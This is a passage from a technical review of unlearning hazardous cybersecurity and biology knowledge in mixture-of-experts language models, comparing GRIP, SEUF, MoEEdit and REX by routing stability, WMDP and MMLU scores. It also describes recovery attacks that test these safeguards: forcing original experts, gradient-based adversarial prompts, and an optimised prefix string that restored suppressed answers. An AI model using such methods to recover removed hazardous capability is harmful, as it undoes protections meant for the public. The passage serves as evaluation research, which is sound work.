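Zhu and colleagues removed WMDP's cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3-30B-A3B and tried to train each version until it had forgotten roughly the same amount. The table shows MMLU scores after unlearning, with WMDP scores in brackets, both as percentages. The original model scored about 70% on MMLU.

| Unlearning method | No constraint | SEUF | GRIP during training | GRIP after training |
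|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 32 (26) | 44 (27) | 51 (24) | 55 (26) |
| KL | 35 (28) | 49 (25) | 58 (27) | 59 (26) |
| NPO | 48 (33) | 53 (34) | 62 (29) | 59 (25) |
| RMU | 35 (26) | 58 (25) | 65 (24) | 66 (28) |

With RMU, GRIP preserved nearly all of the model's general ability at roughly the same level of forgetting. GRIP kept routing stability at 0.94 or higher with every method, compared with 0.21 to 0.45 without a constraint and about 0.90 with SEUF. Its MMLU scores were 6 to 11 points higher than SEUF's. Training took 1.71 times as long with the projection and 1.21 times as long with refitting.

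The remaining damage looks larger on other tests. Models unlearned with GRIP kept 86% to 90% of the original score on MMLU questions given without worked examples, and a similar share on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Without a constraint, the models kept 66% and 69%.

On the MUSE news articles, GRIP raised the score on retain-set questions from 13–21 to 39–43 for KL, NPO and RMU, while SEUF reached 35–38. But with gradient difference, the score was only 11.4 with the projection and 9.4 after refitting, even though routing stability was 0.96 and 1.00 respectively. Steady routing is not enough if unlearning has ruined the experts that the text is routed to.

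The MUSE results also suggest that forgetting may have been incomplete. One MUSE test measures whether an outsider could tell that the articles were in the training data, with zero as the ideal score. GRIP's scores ranged from −26.8 to −42.8, no better overall than the scores without a constraint. Zhu and colleagues read negative values as a sign of too much unlearning, but Shi and colleagues, who created MUSE, define them as a sign of too little. If the experiments followed the benchmark's formula, traces of the articles were still detectable, including in models that no longer reproduced any of the text. Zhu and colleagues base none of their claims on this test.

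The GRIP paper claims that its method nearly matches unlearning in dense models, for which it lists scores of 70% on MMLU and 44.6 on the MUSE retain-set questions. These baselines come from other papers and other models, and even their labels appear to be wrong. The paper attributes the 70% to Zephyr-7B, but in the first version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues gave Zephyr's score as 58.5% before unlearning and 57.0% after. The much larger Yi-34B scored 69.0% after unlearning. The paper attributes the MUSE figures to LLaMA-2-7B and the news articles, but they are identical to those that Shi and colleagues report for ICLM-7B and the Harry Potter books. The only meaningful ceiling for Qwen3-30B-A3B is its own score before unlearning.

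Zhu and colleagues also tested GRIP with RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE, which Zhuang and colleagues had used for SEUF:

| | WMDP | MMLU | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 28 | 38 | 0.35 |
| With SEUF | 25 | 53 | 0.87 |
| With GRIP during training | 25 | 61 | 0.94 |
| With GRIP after training | 27 | 63 | 0.99 |

GRIP leads SEUF by about as much as it does on the bigger model. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because Zhuang and colleagues measured only 59.8% on MMLU before any unlearning. Removing knowledge shouldn't make a model better at general questions, so the two groups probably scored the test differently. Zhu and colleagues don't give their own score for the original model.

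TRACE doesn't try to control the hidden states that reach later routers, yet Xie and colleagues found that the same model lost only about one point on MMLU with it. Careful selection of experts may therefore preserve general ability about as well as GRIP does, at least on this model, but neither group compared the two methods.

### Which constraint works best

Zhu and colleagues tested the design of the constraint by running RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B with several alternatives. They always measured stability on retain-set text, even when they applied the constraint to the forget set.

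| Constraint on the routers | WMDP | MMLU | Stability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 35 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| All scores fixed on retain set | 38 | 68 | 0.96 | 1.67 |
| GRIP's rules on retain set | 24 | 65 | 0.96 | 1.71 |
| Refitting after training | 28 | 66 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Constraint on forget set only | 26 | 41 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| Constraint on both sets | 31 | 64 | 0.96 | 2.10 |

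Fixing all the router scores produced the highest MMLU score, but the model kept much more of its hazardous knowledge, so that MMLU score isn't comparable with GRIP's. GRIP's looser constraints kept routing just as stable and let the model forget. Routing stability depended much more on whether the method used a hard constraint or SEUF's soft penalty than on how many experts were trained. Under the hard constraint, stability was 0.96 whether training updated one expert or all the active ones.

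Constraining the routing of forget-set text did little for MMLU scores, unsurprisingly, since it doesn't protect ordinary text. A better reason to use such a constraint would be to stop the model from sending hazardous questions to other experts, so that unlearning has to change the original ones. Zhu and colleagues didn't report whether these constraints made erasure more thorough.

Some of these results are hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' explanation of GRIP. Freezing the router's weights satisfies every version of the constraint, because a weight change of zero alters no scores. Yet freezing gave a routing stability of only 0.57 and let the model forget normally, with a WMDP score of 26%. Fixing the scores on the retain set is less restrictive than freezing, so it's odd that it hindered forgetting and kept routing so much steadier. Zhu and colleagues say frozen routers are unstable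 because hidden states drift, but the same drift should affect routers trained with the projection.

Routers with some freedom may learn to compensate for the drift. Some of the forgetting may also come from routers sending forget-set text to other experts, so that the experts and hidden states need to change less. This would be a milder form of the shortcut that GRIP is supposed to prevent. Recording which experts process forget-set text before and after unlearning would help distinguish these explanations.

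The results also depend on how strictly GRIP defines the protected directions. Real hidden states vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so GRIP treats a direction as free if the variation along it is below a threshold. Setting the threshold to a hundredth of the default left so few free directions in the later layers that the WMDP score rose from 24% to 31%. Setting it to ten times the default reduced stability to 0.89 and MMLU from 65% to 59%. Tuning the threshold separately for early, middle and late layers did not help. Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison only once per setting and warn against reading much into differences of less than two points.

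### Is the original routing the right target?

GRIP does not formally guarantee that routing will stay the same over a whole training run. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that repeated random corrections approach an update satisfying the rules, but the proof applies only to a single training step with the hidden states held fixed. The high stability was observed in experiments on two models and two forget sets.

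The original routing may not be the right target. A model that never saw the forget set might route even ordinary text differently, because the forget set helped to train the original routers. GRIP is designed to preserve the original routing because training such a model for comparison would be too expensive. This is probably reasonable for a small forget set that has little to do with the rest of the data, but it is less convincing for a subject like virology, which overlaps with a lot of harmless biology. GRIP also preserves any biases in the original routing.

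*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, steadies the routing while editing individual facts. It limits how the experts can change, rather than how the routers can. The method collects the internal activations that an expert produces on text to be preserved, then removes from each update the part that would act on those activations. The expert's output on that text stays the same, so the routers in later layers receive the same inputs as before. This targets the drift that GRIP's projection does not control.

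Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, all in its early layers, and compared the experts selected in layers 11 to 40 before and after. They used the same measure of overlap as in GRIP:

| | Edited facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.24–0.30 | 0.25–0.31 |
| MoEEdit without the projection | 0.73–0.74 | 0.73–0.74 |
| MoEEdit | 0.87–0.90 | 0.87–0.90 |

The model gave the new answer for 99.3% of the edited facts. The overlap for these facts shows that changing experts can alter a model's answer about a fact while the question still goes to mostly the same experts. GRIP is meant to achieve this for hazardous knowledge, but its stability figures cover only retain-set text.

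However, replacing a fact is a much smaller change than removing a whole subject. Virology text in a forget set is likely to produce many of the same activations as ordinary biology text, so a projection that protects those activations would also block much of the unlearning. RMU poses a further problem because it distorts hidden states, which will probably shift the routing of forget-set text even if the experts process ordinary text exactly as before.

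## Is the knowledge still in the model after unlearning?

Routers alone can make a mixture-of-experts model fail questions that its experts still have the knowledge to answer, as Zhuang and colleagues showed by applying gradient ascent to different parts of the model. Their full scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, in per cent, were:

| Parts trained | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
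|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.0 |
| Routers and experts | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Routers only | 25.3 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 33.2 |
| Experts only | 25.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 34.4 |

After routers-only runs, both models did no better than guessing on WMDP, even though putting the original routers back would restore the original models exactly. A low WMDP score is therefore not evidence of erasure if the routers have changed.

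But the routers did not hide the hacking knowledge selectively. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score s on a four-choice test is then

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this formula, training only the routers cut Qwen1.5-MoE's knowledge of the MMLU answers from 46% to 6%. A model that does this badly on multiple-choice questions in general will also do badly on the ones about hacking. Gradient ascent has no retain loss to discourage such a broad decline, so the experiment shows that routing can hide knowledge, but not that it can hide one subject without affecting the others.

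A collapse like this is unsurprising if the routers' new choices are bad enough. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), a model with intact parameters used eight random experts per token instead of the eight its router ranked highest. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 1,667%. Keeping the router's chosen experts but discarding the weights it assigned to them raised perplexity by only about 50%.

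The experts-only runs don't isolate erasure either. Routing can still shift when the routers' weights are frozen, so some of the drop in those runs could come from rerouting.

### Forcing the original experts

Zhu and colleagues tested whether rerouting was hiding the knowledge, using a method they call expert forcing. They ran a WMDP question through the original model and recorded which experts each layer selected. Then they ran the same question through the unlearned model, overrode its routers so that it used the recorded experts, and checked the answer. They did this only for questions whose routing changed during unlearning, because forcing would have no effect on the others.

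They applied the test to Qwen3-30B-A3B after unlearning with RMU alone, RMU with SEUF (which trains one expert and its router) or RMU with GRIP (which constrains the routers during training). They don't give the model's WMDP score before unlearning, which is needed to tell how much of the lost accuracy forcing recovered. The nearest substitute is the 60.1% that the dense model Qwen3-32B scores on the same cybersecurity test in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026). Qwen3-32B also scores 81% on MMLU, compared with about 70% for Zhu and colleagues' model, so that model's original WMDP score may well be lower. The last two columns show the share of the lost accuracy that forcing recovers if the original score was 60% or 50%.

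| | Own routing | Original experts forced | Loss recovered, if 60% | Loss recovered, if 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 26% | 37% | 32% | 46% |
| RMU with SEUF | 25% | 33% | 23% | 32% |
| RMU with GRIP | 24% | 27% | 8% | 12% |

Without a constraint, rerouting seems to explain a third to a half of the lost accuracy. Most of the loss remained after the original experts were back in use. With GRIP, undoing the rerouting recovered almost nothing.

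These shares are also rough because the forced scores cover only questions whose routing changed, while the scores under the model's own routing are the same as its scores on the whole WMDP cybersecurity test. If the questions with changed routing are easier or harder than the rest, forcing does not explain all of the difference between the scores. This matters little for RMU alone, which probably changed the routing of nearly every question, but it could matter for GRIP.

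The experiment's method is also not entirely clear. One version of the paper describes forcing the original experts, as above, while another describes forcing the top five experts that the unlearned model's router had not selected, yet the scores are the same in both. The introduction of one version also claims that GRIP reduced recovery from 61% to 3%, but no score in the table corresponds to 61%.

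Zhu and colleagues repeated the test while varying the constraint on the routers and the number of experts trained. The figures are the percentage points that forcing added:

| | One expert trained | All active experts trained |
|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty on the routers | 8 | 7 |
| Hard constraint on the routers | 7 | 3 |

Forcing recovered clearly less only when both changes were made, so that the routers were under a hard constraint and training could change all the active experts. The other three results are too close to rank, since a one-point difference could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training more experts makes erasure deeper, provided the routing stays steady.

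### Why a failed recovery doesn't prove erasure

The SEUF results show that expert forcing can miss much of the knowledge left in a model. SEUF changes only one of the 6,144 routed experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the rest still have their original weights, as do the attention layers. Yet forcing the original experts raised the score only to 33%. The evidence on localisation makes it very unlikely that the one changed expert held most of what the model knew about hacking, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the weights and the test couldn't reach it.

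A simple explanation is that RMU pushes the hidden states of forget-set tokens toward one random vector. In the extreme case, two different hacking questions would reach a later expert as almost the same vector. The expert would then produce almost the same output for both, even if its weights were intact and it was the right expert for those questions. Overriding the router wouldn't help, because that doesn't repair the expert's input.

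The same problem limits what GRIP's three-point recovery can show. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a sign of genuine erasure, but if GRIP also keeps hazardous questions close to their original routes, forcing those routes changes little and so can't recover much, whether or not the experts have lost the knowledge. The low recovery is good evidence that GRIP doesn't hide knowledge mainly by rerouting. GRIP could still hide knowledge by disturbing hidden states.

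Some experiments leave a large part of the model unchanged by design. When Zhuang and colleagues applied RMU without SEUF, they trained experts in only three layers. Anything stored in the other layers' experts therefore survived, though the disturbed hidden states may have made it unusable. TRACE also leaves every unselected expert unchanged, and Xie and colleagues report no attempt to recover the knowledge afterwards.

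Expert forcing is more useful as a diagnostic than as a simulation of a real attack. To know which experts to force, an attacker would need the original model, and someone who has the original model has no reason to attack the unlearned one. An attacker without it would have to guess the routes, search for them, or train the unlearned model further.

### Trying to recover the knowledge with prompts

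Users who can only send prompts can't override the routers, but the wording of a prompt influences which experts the routers select. Zhuang and colleagues tested whether adversarial prompts could recover facts about RWKU's famous people from DeepSeek-V2-Lite after unlearning with SEUF and gradient ascent. For each of 400 questions, an automated search with access to the model's weights adjusted a prompt for up to 5,000 steps to make the model begin its reply as if it were about to answer. The model scored 0.01 both with and without these prompts, on a scale from 0 (no overlap with the correct answer) to 1 (complete overlap).

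This is good evidence that the model wasn't just declining to answer. It is weaker evidence about whether the facts were still there, because the search rewarded an agreeable opening rather than a correct answer. That approach suits models trained to refuse, but gradient ascent trains a model to give the facts a low probability. Zhuang and colleagues also scored only replies that contained the word "answer", and they don't report how many did.

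The attack may also have failed because its adversarial prompts still used the targeted expert. They lowered the router's weight for that expert, but it remained the most heavily weighted in its layer. Zhuang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. But if that expert blocks the facts, prompts that still use it will probably fail even when the rest of the model holds those facts. A search that rewarded prompts for avoiding the targeted expert would be a harder test.

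Attacks that target the answers themselves can do much better, at least on dense models. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses one that placed the same 100-token string before every question. RMU had lowered the dense model Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64% to 30%, and the attack raised it to nearly 55%.

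Such a success isn't conclusive either, because the string may supply the answers. A four-choice answer takes two bits to specify, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right takes roughly 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary can carry about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues confirmed that a string can supply answers in practice. They trained a copy of a small Llama model to memorise the test answers, then used that copy to optimise a string. Adding the string to the questions raised the original Llama model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had not undergone any unlearning.

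The result can also depend on how the model has to answer. Feng and colleagues found that the attack nearly restored the original accuracy when they took the most probable answer letter as the model's choice, but helped little when they judged the model on the text of the answers.

Expert forcing might have a similar flaw. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 of 128 experts, so one layer's choice for one token can carry about 40 bits. The recorded routes come from a model that can answer the questions, and routing is known to differ between questions a model gets right and those it gets wrong. Some of the 11 points recovered after RMU could therefore have come from the routes. As a control, researchers could force the same routes on a model never trained on hacking and check whether its score also rises.

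Zhu and colleagues also tried simpler prompts on models unlearned with GRIP and SEUF and on a dense reference model. Some prompts put worked examples before the question, and others rephrased it. These prompts need no access to the weights and are closer to what an ordinary user might try. They can recover knowledge when the unlearning depends on a particular wording or question format, but not when it blocks the knowledge however the question is asked.

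They measure recovery as the rise in accuracy averaged over the two kinds of prompt, which could hide a case where only one kind works. The comparison with a dense model is also uneven, because the reference for WMDP, Zephyr-7B, scored only 42.9% on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning, according to Li and colleagues. It could recover at most about 18 points above guessing, perhaps half as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a smaller rise for Zephyr wouldn't show that unlearning had removed more of its knowledge.

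### How to separate rerouting from changes in the experts

Zeng and colleagues measured changes in routing and in the experts' internal features for the characters that their role-playing models were supposed to keep. After unlearning with gradient difference, both changed widely in the version with overlapping experts but stayed fairly stable in the version trained to separate the characters. Because the two changed together, we can't tell from these measurements which one caused the damage to the retained characters.

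Training can evidently change what experts do with little change in which tokens they receive. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning a model on new tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the routing considerably, so rerouting isn't unique to unlearning. ExpertCondenser, the method the paper proposes, left the routing almost unchanged and altered the layers' outputs more.

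A swap test would separate the two effects. It would combine the original or unlearned model's choices of experts with the original or unlearned weights:

| | Original weights | Unlearned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original choices | Original model | Expert forcing |
| Unlearned model's choices | Not yet tested | Unlearned model |

No study of unlearning in mixture-of-experts models appears to have run the original model with the unlearned model's routing, so the complete test is still a proposal. A researcher would record which experts the unlearned model's routers select on WMDP questions and the weight each expert receives, then make the original model use the same experts and weights. Copying only the routers' parameters into the original model would not be enough, because a router selects different experts when its inputs change.

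Suppose the original model scores 60% and unlearning lowers the score to 26%, a loss of 34 points. The unlearned model scores 37% when forced to use the original model's expert choices, and the original model scores 40% when forced to use the unlearned model's choices. Restoring the original choices therefore recovers 11 points, so rerouting alone blocks those answers. Restoring the original weights recovers 14, so the changed weights alone block those. Either change is enough to block the remaining 9. Expert forcing on its own would miss those 9 points and understate the effect of rerouting. This breakdown assumes that no swap makes the model fail a question it would otherwise have answered.

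GRIP's post-training version nearly carries out one half of this test. It refits the routers after unlearning, and WMDP scores stayed near chance. But the refitting is meant to restore the routing of ordinary text, so hazardous questions may still have gone to different experts than before unlearning.

Even the full swap test would not show whether an expert has lost its knowledge or is receiving a disturbed input. To test this, a researcher could take the hidden states that reach an expert in the original model, feed them to the unlearned version of that expert, and compare the outputs. If the outputs match, the expert still does what it did before, and something else causes the failure. A difference would be ambiguous, because RMU can train an expert to add a large meaningless vector to its output while much of its stored knowledge remains in its weights.

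## Can hazardous knowledge be moved into experts that are then deleted?

SEUF, TRACE and GRIP change experts that stay in the published model, so some of the knowledge may survive in them. Deleting an expert removes whatever knowledge it holds, but ordinary training spreads a topic over many experts and mixes it with other subjects. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), which instead adds new experts to a finished model, tries to shift the hazardous knowledge into them, and deletes them before the developer publishes the weights. The developer can keep the deleted experts and put them back for authorised users, such as researchers working on defences.

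They tested REX on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, with biology and cybersecurity as separate targets. The hazardous text came from WMDP's forget sets, and the general text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. According to its model card, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* is a version of Qwen3.5 with further pretraining on scientific material, so similar results on these two models are weaker evidence than similar results on unrelated models.

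### Copying the experts that hazardous text uses

REX first counts how often the router selects each expert on hazardous and on general text, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{hazardous}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

Suppose the router selects one expert for 40% of hazardous tokens and 38% of general ones, and a second expert for 12% of hazardous tokens and 1% of general ones. The differences are 2 and 11 points, so REX ranks the second expert higher even though the router selects the first for far more hazardous tokens. This should keep REX from selecting the "standing committee" of experts, which SEUF and TRACE may select because they use only forget-set text.

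In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their rows in the router, and adds a little random noise to the copies. These copies are the removable experts. Qwen3.5 gets 320 of them, which gives it 3% more routed experts.

REX then weakens the experts it copied by scaling them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model and subject. At full strength, these originals would compete with the copies for hazardous tokens. Setting the originals to zero would severely damage general ability, according to Jin and colleagues.

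### Separating the two kinds of text

The next stage trains the model on both hazardous and general text. It updates only the routed experts and the routers, while attention and the shared experts stay frozen. For biology, Qwen3.5 processed 164 million hazardous tokens and 109 million general ones. For cybersecurity, where the forget set is much smaller, it processed 7 million and 5 million.

During training, hazardous tokens update only the removable experts, general tokens update only the original experts, and both update the routers. On general text, REX also sets the removable experts' scores to minus infinity before the layer picks its top eight, so only the original experts process that text. The design is meant to confine new hazardous knowledge to the removable experts, while hazardous knowledge already in the original experts fades because training no longer reinforces it.

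Two extra losses steer the routers. Let $\bar z$ be the share of the router's weight that goes to the removable experts, averaged over the tokens in a batch and over the layers. The mass loss sets a floor for this share on hazardous text and a ceiling on general text:

$$L_{\text{hazardous}} = \lambda_h\,[\tau_h - \bar z]_+ \qquad\qquad L_{\text{general}} = \lambda_s\,[\bar z - \tau_s]_+$$

The brackets equal the amount inside them, or zero if that amount is negative. For Qwen3.5, the floor $\tau_h$ was 75% and the ceiling $\tau_s$ was 2%. With $\lambda_h = 6$, a share of 60% on hazardous text gives a loss of 6 × 0.15 = 0.9.

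A ceiling on the average share is not enough, because a removable expert can take another expert's place in the top eight while receiving little weight. The rank loss therefore acts on the selection itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\big[\max\big(0,\; \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big)\big]$$

Here $s_K$ is the lowest score among the original experts in the top k, $h_{\max}$ is the highest score of any removable expert, and δ is a margin of 0.1. In the earlier layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 and k = 2, $s_K$ is 1.0. A removable expert with a score of 1.2 would replace expert 2, and the loss is 0.1 − (1.0 − 1.2) = 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the removable expert's score falls to 0.9. The rank loss is needed because REX blocks the removable experts on general text only during this stage, and the router can select any of them in normal use.

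The complete objective is the ordinary prediction error plus the mass loss plus 30 times the rank loss. Just after copying, the removable experts received 17% to 27% of the router's weight on hazardous biology text. After this training, they received 65% to 76% on that text and 35% to 47% on cybersecurity text. Their share of the weight on general text was highest in Intern-S2 after the biology run, at 20%, ten times the ceiling.

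The training settings show that less knowledge moved than the method's name suggests. In four of the six experiments, including both on Qwen3.5, the learning rate for the removable experts was zero. Training on hazardous text therefore changed only the routers, and the removable experts remained noisy copies of eight original experts per layer. In Qwen3.5, this meant that no knowledge of the subject could move into them from the other 248 experts in each layer. The removable experts were trained only in the biology experiments on Intern-S2 and Gemma 4.

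### Deletion, cleanup and the results

REX then deletes the removable experts and their rows in the routers, which returns the model to its original size. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the rest of the model, so Jin and colleagues finish with a short RMU run. On Qwen3.5, this run changes only the routed and shared experts in layers 7 to 9.

To see what each step contributes, they also applied the same cleanup to the original model without any copying or deletion. In each cell below, the first number is the WMDP score for the target subject and the second is the MMLU score, both in per cent:

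| | Original | Deletion only | Cleanup only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 / 82.4 | 62.9 / 78.6 | 41.6 / 81.8 | 32.4 / 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 / 85.0 | 64.3 / 82.3 | 33.3 / 84.5 | 29.6 / 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 / 74.3 | 70.2 / 72.1 | 48.5 / 72.2 | 33.6 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6 / 82.4 | 43.2 / 81.0 | 31.8 / 82.3 | 28.2 / 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9 / 85.0 | 45.1 / 84.2 | 30.9 / 84.9 | 26.3 / 84.1 |
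| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8 / 74.3 | 48.1 / 73.6 | 30.9 / 72.1 | 29.4 / 71.9 |

Combining deletion with the cleanup gave the lowest hazardous score every time, but most of the reduction came from the cleanup. In biology, deletion alone removed between 16% and 35% of the accuracy above guessing, while the cleanup alone removed between 56% and 86%. Jin and colleagues call the cleanup "light", which fits the amount of training it uses better than the size of its effect.

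Deletion also seems to account for most of the loss in general ability. After biology unlearning, Qwen3.5 lost about five points on MMLU with both steps, but less than one point with the cleanup alone. Scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, stayed above 91% of their original values in every experiment. School mathematics scores also usually fell little, except that Gemma 4's dropped from 71.4% to 53.6% after cybersecurity unlearning.

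### Does it matter which experts are deleted?

Deleting any 320 experts might harm a model's knowledge of biology, so Jin and colleagues compared deleting the removable experts with deleting random ones. They tested Intern-S2 after the separation training and before the cleanup, when it scored 79.4% on hazardous biology. Deleting the removable experts lowered the score to 64.3%, while deleting eight random original experts per layer left it at 78.9% on average over five random choices. MMLU scores after the two kinds of deletion were almost the same, at 82.3% and 82.4%.

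This shows that the retrained model depends on its removable experts for biology. That is expected, because the training pushed the routers to send biology text to them. The random deletions also left all the removable experts in place to process that text. A stricter control would repeat the whole procedure but choose the experts to copy and weaken at random. If deleting the copies then reduced biology performance about as much, the choice of experts would matter little, and the model's dependence on the copies would come mainly from the training.

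Another experiment on Intern-S2 left out parts of the separation training. The first two columns of numbers give the hazardous-biology score before and after deletion, without any cleanup:

| Steps used | With removable experts | After deletion | Points lost by deletion | MMLU after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 | 82.3 |
| No block on general text | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 | 82.2 |
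| No routing losses | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 | 83.6 |
| Separate updates only | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 | 83.3 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the block and the routing losses both help to move existing knowledge out of the original experts. The full method leaves the least hazardous knowledge after deletion. However, deleting the experts lowers the score by 14 to 16 points in every version, and by slightly more without the extra steps. The extra steps mainly lower the score while the removable experts are still attached, which looks more like losing knowledge than moving it. Some of the differences, such as the 1.6 points between the first two rows, are also small for single runs on about 1,300 questions.

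All four versions began with the same copies and the same weakened originals, so the experiment can't show how much the copying and weakening achieve by themselves. Deleting the copies before any training would show this. That test would be especially useful for Qwen3.5, whose copies never changed, because part of its 20-point loss from deletion may come from having 320 original experts at half strength.

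Routing may explain another part. In the Qwen3.5 biology run, the routers' rows for the original experts were trained partly on hazardous text, with a learning rate 40 times that of the experts. Those rows stay in the model after deletion. The routers may therefore send hazardous questions to original experts that handle them poorly, even when better ones are available. Expert forcing, Zhu and colleagues' test for rerouting, could check this, but Jin and colleagues report no such test.

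### REX against nine other methods

Jin and colleagues also applied nine unlearning methods that adjust existing parameters, including gradient difference, NPO and RMU. They counted a method as collapsed and excluded it if the model lost more than half its original score on any of four general tests. Gradient ascent collapsed in all six experiments. The table compares REX with the best remaining method in each case, judged by WMDP. PDU flattens the model's predictions on hazardous text while keeping its error on general text below a set limit.

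| | REX, WMDP | REX, MMLU | Best other method | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4 | 77.2 | RMU | 44.1 | 82.4 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6 | 81.0 | RMU | 37.4 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6 | 68.7 | Gradient difference | 28.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 28.2 | 80.7 | RMU | 27.5 | 81.8 |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 26.3 | 84.1 | PDU | 27.8 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 29.4 | 71.9 | PDU | 25.1 | 73.7 |

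REX removed the most hazardous knowledge in three of the six experiments and was never more than five points behind in the others. Its strength at this stage is consistency, because the best alternative changes from case to case. But the best alternative had a higher MMLU score every time, so REX doesn't offer a better trade-off overall. On Gemma 4, gradient difference ruined the model's school mathematics. RMU avoided that and still beat REX on both WMDP and MMLU, scoring 29.2% on hazardous biology.

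The cleanup in the earlier table is itself a form of RMU. Used alone, it left Gemma 4 at 48.5% on biology, while the separately tuned RMU reached 29.2%. Much of the 15-point improvement that deletion seems to bring on Gemma 4 may therefore come from cleanup settings that suit the original model badly. On Intern-S2, the cleanup alone did better than the tuned RMU (33.3% against 37.4%), and REX beat the cleanup alone by less than four points.

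None of the nine methods was designed for mixture-of-experts models. The comparison omits SEUF, TRACE and GRIP, so it's unclear whether moving knowledge into new experts works better than carefully changing the existing ones. Jin and colleagues base their main case for REX on results after further fine-tuning.

### The loss of ordinary biology

Biology unlearning with REX lowers MMLU scores mostly on questions about other areas of biology and health. The ten MMLU subjects in those areas make up 15% of the questions but account for 57% to 75% of the decline.

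| | Biology and health, before | after REX | Other subjects, before | after REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

A loss of 20 points would matter to a medical student or a biology teacher using the public model. The pattern is the same for cybersecurity, where scores in the four computer science subjects drop by 15 to 23 points.

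Jin and colleagues see these losses partly as a sign of thorough removal. After the cleanup alone, Intern-S2 still scored 85.8% on the biology and health subjects, though its hazardous-biology score had fallen to 33.3%. They infer that the cleanup only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions, while deletion also removes the surrounding knowledge. This is plausible, since a model that retains that much biology has probably kept some of the knowledge behind the WMDP questions. But the comparison could equally favour the cleanup, because deletion lowered the hazardous score by another four points and the ordinary biology score by almost 18. Deep removal without deletion can do just as much damage to ordinary biology, though. On Gemma 4, the separately tuned RMU left these subjects at 60.4%, close to REX's 59.8%.

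The choice of general text probably contributes to the losses. REX looks for experts that the model uses more for biology papers than for educational web pages, and those are likely to be experts for biology in general. Comparing the papers with harmless biology text might give a narrower selection. Xie and colleagues found that a closely related retain set helped gradient difference in much the same way. But comparing two kinds of biology text might also leave few experts to choose from, if the model uses mostly the same ones for both.

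### Do the removable experts store the knowledge?

Jin and colleagues infer from one striking result that the removable experts store the hazardous knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, with every other parameter unchanged. Before the cleanup, however, the same experts made much less difference:

| | Before cleanup, with removable experts | Before cleanup, without | After cleanup, with | After cleanup, without |
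|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 81.8 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 79.4 | 64.3 | 61.9 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 76.2 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6 | 43.2 | 46.5 | 28.2 |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 57.9 | 45.1 | 52.8 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 49.6 | 48.1 | 38.9 | 29.4 |

Before the cleanup, Qwen3.5 scored 19 points higher in biology with the removable experts attached than without them. After the cleanup, the gap was 48 points. On Gemma 4, the gap grew from 6 points to 37. The cleanup ran while the experts were detached, so it changed the rest of the model but not the experts.

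The score of 62.9% is the main problem for the inference. Corrected for guessing, it implies that Qwen3.5 could still answer about half the questions without its removable experts, compared with 78% originally. The knowledge behind those answers was in the weights that REX publishes. The cleanup then lowered the score to 32.4% by changing experts in only three of 40 layers, leaving the other 37 layers identical. Either those three layers held most of the remaining knowledge, which seems unlikely, or much of it is still in the published model and the cleanup has made it hard to use.

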